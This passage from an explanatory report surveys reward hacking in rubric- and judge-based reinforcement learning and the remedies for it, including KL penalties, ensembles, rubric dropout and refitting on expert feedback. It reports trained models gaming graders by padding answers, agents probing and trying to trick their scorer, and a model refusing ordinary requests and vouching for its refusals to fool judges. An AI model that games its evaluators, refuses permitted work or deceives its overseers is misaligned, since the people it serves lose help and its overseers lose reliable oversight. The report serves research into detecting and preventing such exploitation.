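With a weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the stronger LLMs' scores soon levelled off. The researchers examined the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit at each stage. In medicine, the share of these that all three stronger LLMs rejected grew from 39% to 65% with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Many of the weak grader's errors involved giving credit for answers that met only some parts of a criterion.

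But a strong grader did not solve the problem. When the three stronger LLMs compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by about 1 point but lowered factual correctness by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% depended on whether claims were correct or on leaving something out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that an AI can satisfy a criterion about advising patients to see a doctor by adding a standard disclaimer, without any real reasoning about safety. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational. LLMs made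 the rubric-free comparisons, and human experts might have judged the answers differently.

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one an AI has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted known biases in a judge so they could see when training began to exploit them.

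More capable agents may also investigate the scoring directly. In August 2026, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that agents in a security evaluation had tried to find out how they were being scored and to trick the scorer (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

### Why predicting the overseer isn't enough

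A paramorphic model reproduces a judge's ratings without necessarily following the same steps. Such a model can be enough for rating ordinary reports because, whichever cues it uses, it will predict well as long as those cues keep varying together as they did in the sample. Training an AI to score well on the model can break those relationships.

Hoffman's two formulas, J = X + Y and J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY), are an extreme case. They agree only when X + Y is not negative. The second formula gives a report with X = Y = −25 a score of 50, so an agent trained against it could get high scores for terrible work.

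A similar problem arises with the formula that estimated the number of useful test logs by subtracting padding files from the total. An agent trained to score well on it could attach hundreds of padding files that the formula doesn't count as padding. This would sharply raise the agent's score without changing the overseer's ratings.

The detailed results from Liu and colleagues, whose judges' agreement with a large LLM did not predict how training would turn out, include a striking reversal. These are four of the judges, with agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect:

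| Judge used in training | Agreement with the large LLM | Large LLM's final scores for the trained AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, given rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Low |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning imitated from the large LLM | 85.9 | High |

The judge with the lowest agreement led to the highest scores, perhaps because imitating the large LLM's reasoning had made it a better model of how that LLM judges.

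However, the small trained AI earned those scores by refusing ordinary requests and then vouching for its own refusals, which fooled both the judge and the large LLM. The researchers added a warning about this tactic to the large LLM's instructions, but it was still fooled. The tactic also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular benchmark, where the small AI scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

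So using a model that follows an overseer's reasoning more closely may protect against outputs that wrongly score well with the model alone, but it can also train an AI to fool the overseer. If the overseer in the three-cue example actually rewards length, training agents on even a perfect model of that overseer will lead them to pad their reports.

### Are explicit policies easier to fool?

An explicit policy can be easier to satisfy superficially. A person can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but can't list every way an answer could mislead. A rubric therefore tends to reward additions, which an AI can keep making. A person who reads the whole answer may notice that it has become bloated, even without a written rule against bloat.

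An AI can find out by trial and error what a policy rewards, so hiding the policy inside a neural network doesn't stop the AI from exploiting it. The reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments had no readable criteria, and the AI still learned to exploit them.

An explicit policy has the advantage that people can inspect it for faults. Because the criteria were written down, Mahmoud and colleagues could classify almost 13,000 of them and find the bias towards additions. In the three-cue example, anyone can see that each page earns 2 points and delete that term. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair a rubric's defects before training begins, whereas most other remedies act during training.

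It is less clear how much such repairs help. The rubrics in Liu and colleagues' experiment improved the judge's agreement with the large LLM but did not prevent exploitation. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, rewrote their rubrics several times as training exposed problems, and found little improvement after the first rewrite. An explicit policy seems to help more with diagnosing exploitation than with reducing it. That is still useful if developers check for exploitation, but they may be worse off if they assume that a readable rubric is safe.

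### How well the remedies have worked

**Limiting optimisation.** In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on quality as stopping training earlier. It did not let the AI reach higher quality for the same KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a penalty did not stop the AI from exploiting judges that gave scores without reasoning, and larger judges only delayed the exploitation.

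Stopping early works if the developer knows when to stop, but the training reward doesn't show when. With Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader, the reward was still rising at or near the end of training, long after the stronger LLMs' scores had peaked. They found a useful signal by having the AI write answers with the rubric in view at each stage, then measuring how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap stopped closing within 100 training steps of the peak in all four of their main runs. A developer can use it to detect when the AI has stopped learning what the rubric rewards, but not to check whether the rubric rewards the right things.

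**Ensembles.** A developer can fit several reward models and combine their scores, or give low scores to outputs they disagree on. Aouad and colleagues cite two studies that found benefits, one with a title that includes the words "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking." Ensembles, like averages of judges, don't remove mistakes that all their members share.

**Changing the rubric at random.** In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the target keeps changing. Leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and kept the reward on the full rubric close to that of ordinary training. However, an answer's score averaged over many random selections is about the same as its score on the full rubric, and no selection can contain a penalty that the rubric lacks. The method therefore probably slows exploitation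 without removing the incentive for it.

A developer can pause training, collect fresh judgments of the AI's current outputs, and refit the captured policy. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final quality by βd ln k. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first.

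Ye and Benton did test refitting, with a strong LLM standing in for the expert. They trained one AI to write short stories and another to plan research on AI alignment. A weaker LLM supplied the training reward, and the expert periodically graded new outputs in writing. The table shows how much of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores each method achieved:

| Source of the training reward | Stories | Research plans |
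|---|---|---|
| Weaker LLM with the expert's instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Weaker LLM with rubrics based on the expert's feedback | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Weaker LLM retrained on the expert's written grading | 80% to 100% | 100% |

Retraining on the written grading worked far better than rewriting the instructions, and needed fewer judgments than training directly on the expert's scores. For stories, it achieved the full improvement with a third as many judgments, and about 80% of it with as few as one-twentieth. For research plans, it achieved the full improvement with a tenth as many.

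The written comments mattered a great deal. When Ye and Benton fitted a model to the expert's scores alone, as Hoffman did with his judges, the AI overoptimised against that model within 200 training steps after every refit. A score of 60 doesn't show whether a story lost marks for its plot or its style, so the model has to infer the reason from correlations, while a comment can give the reason directly. A model trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores.

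This is the most encouraging result of the group, but it covers only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. The approach still needs a lot of expert time. For stories, the version that needed the least grading began with 3,000 graded examples and added 1,500 at each update. If a human expert needed 20 minutes for each example, the first 3,000 would take 1,000 hours.

Expert judgments of new outputs can also show whether training is still working. Ye and Benton used about 100 judgments at a time to see whether quality had begun to fall. They needed about 1,000 to estimate the correlation between the training reward and the expert's scores. That correlation fell during training, but the expert's scores sometimes went down even while it was positive.

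Refitting and fresh checks correct a captured policy where it differs from the overseer, but not where the overseer's own judgment is wrong. If agents have learned to pad their reports and the overseer likes long reports, the overseer's fresh ratings will rise along with the training reward, and the refitted policy will still reward length. To catch this, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same overseer, such as a full audit of a random sample of tasks, automatic tests that the agent can't see, or specialists who judge the work without the rubric or the agent's own report.
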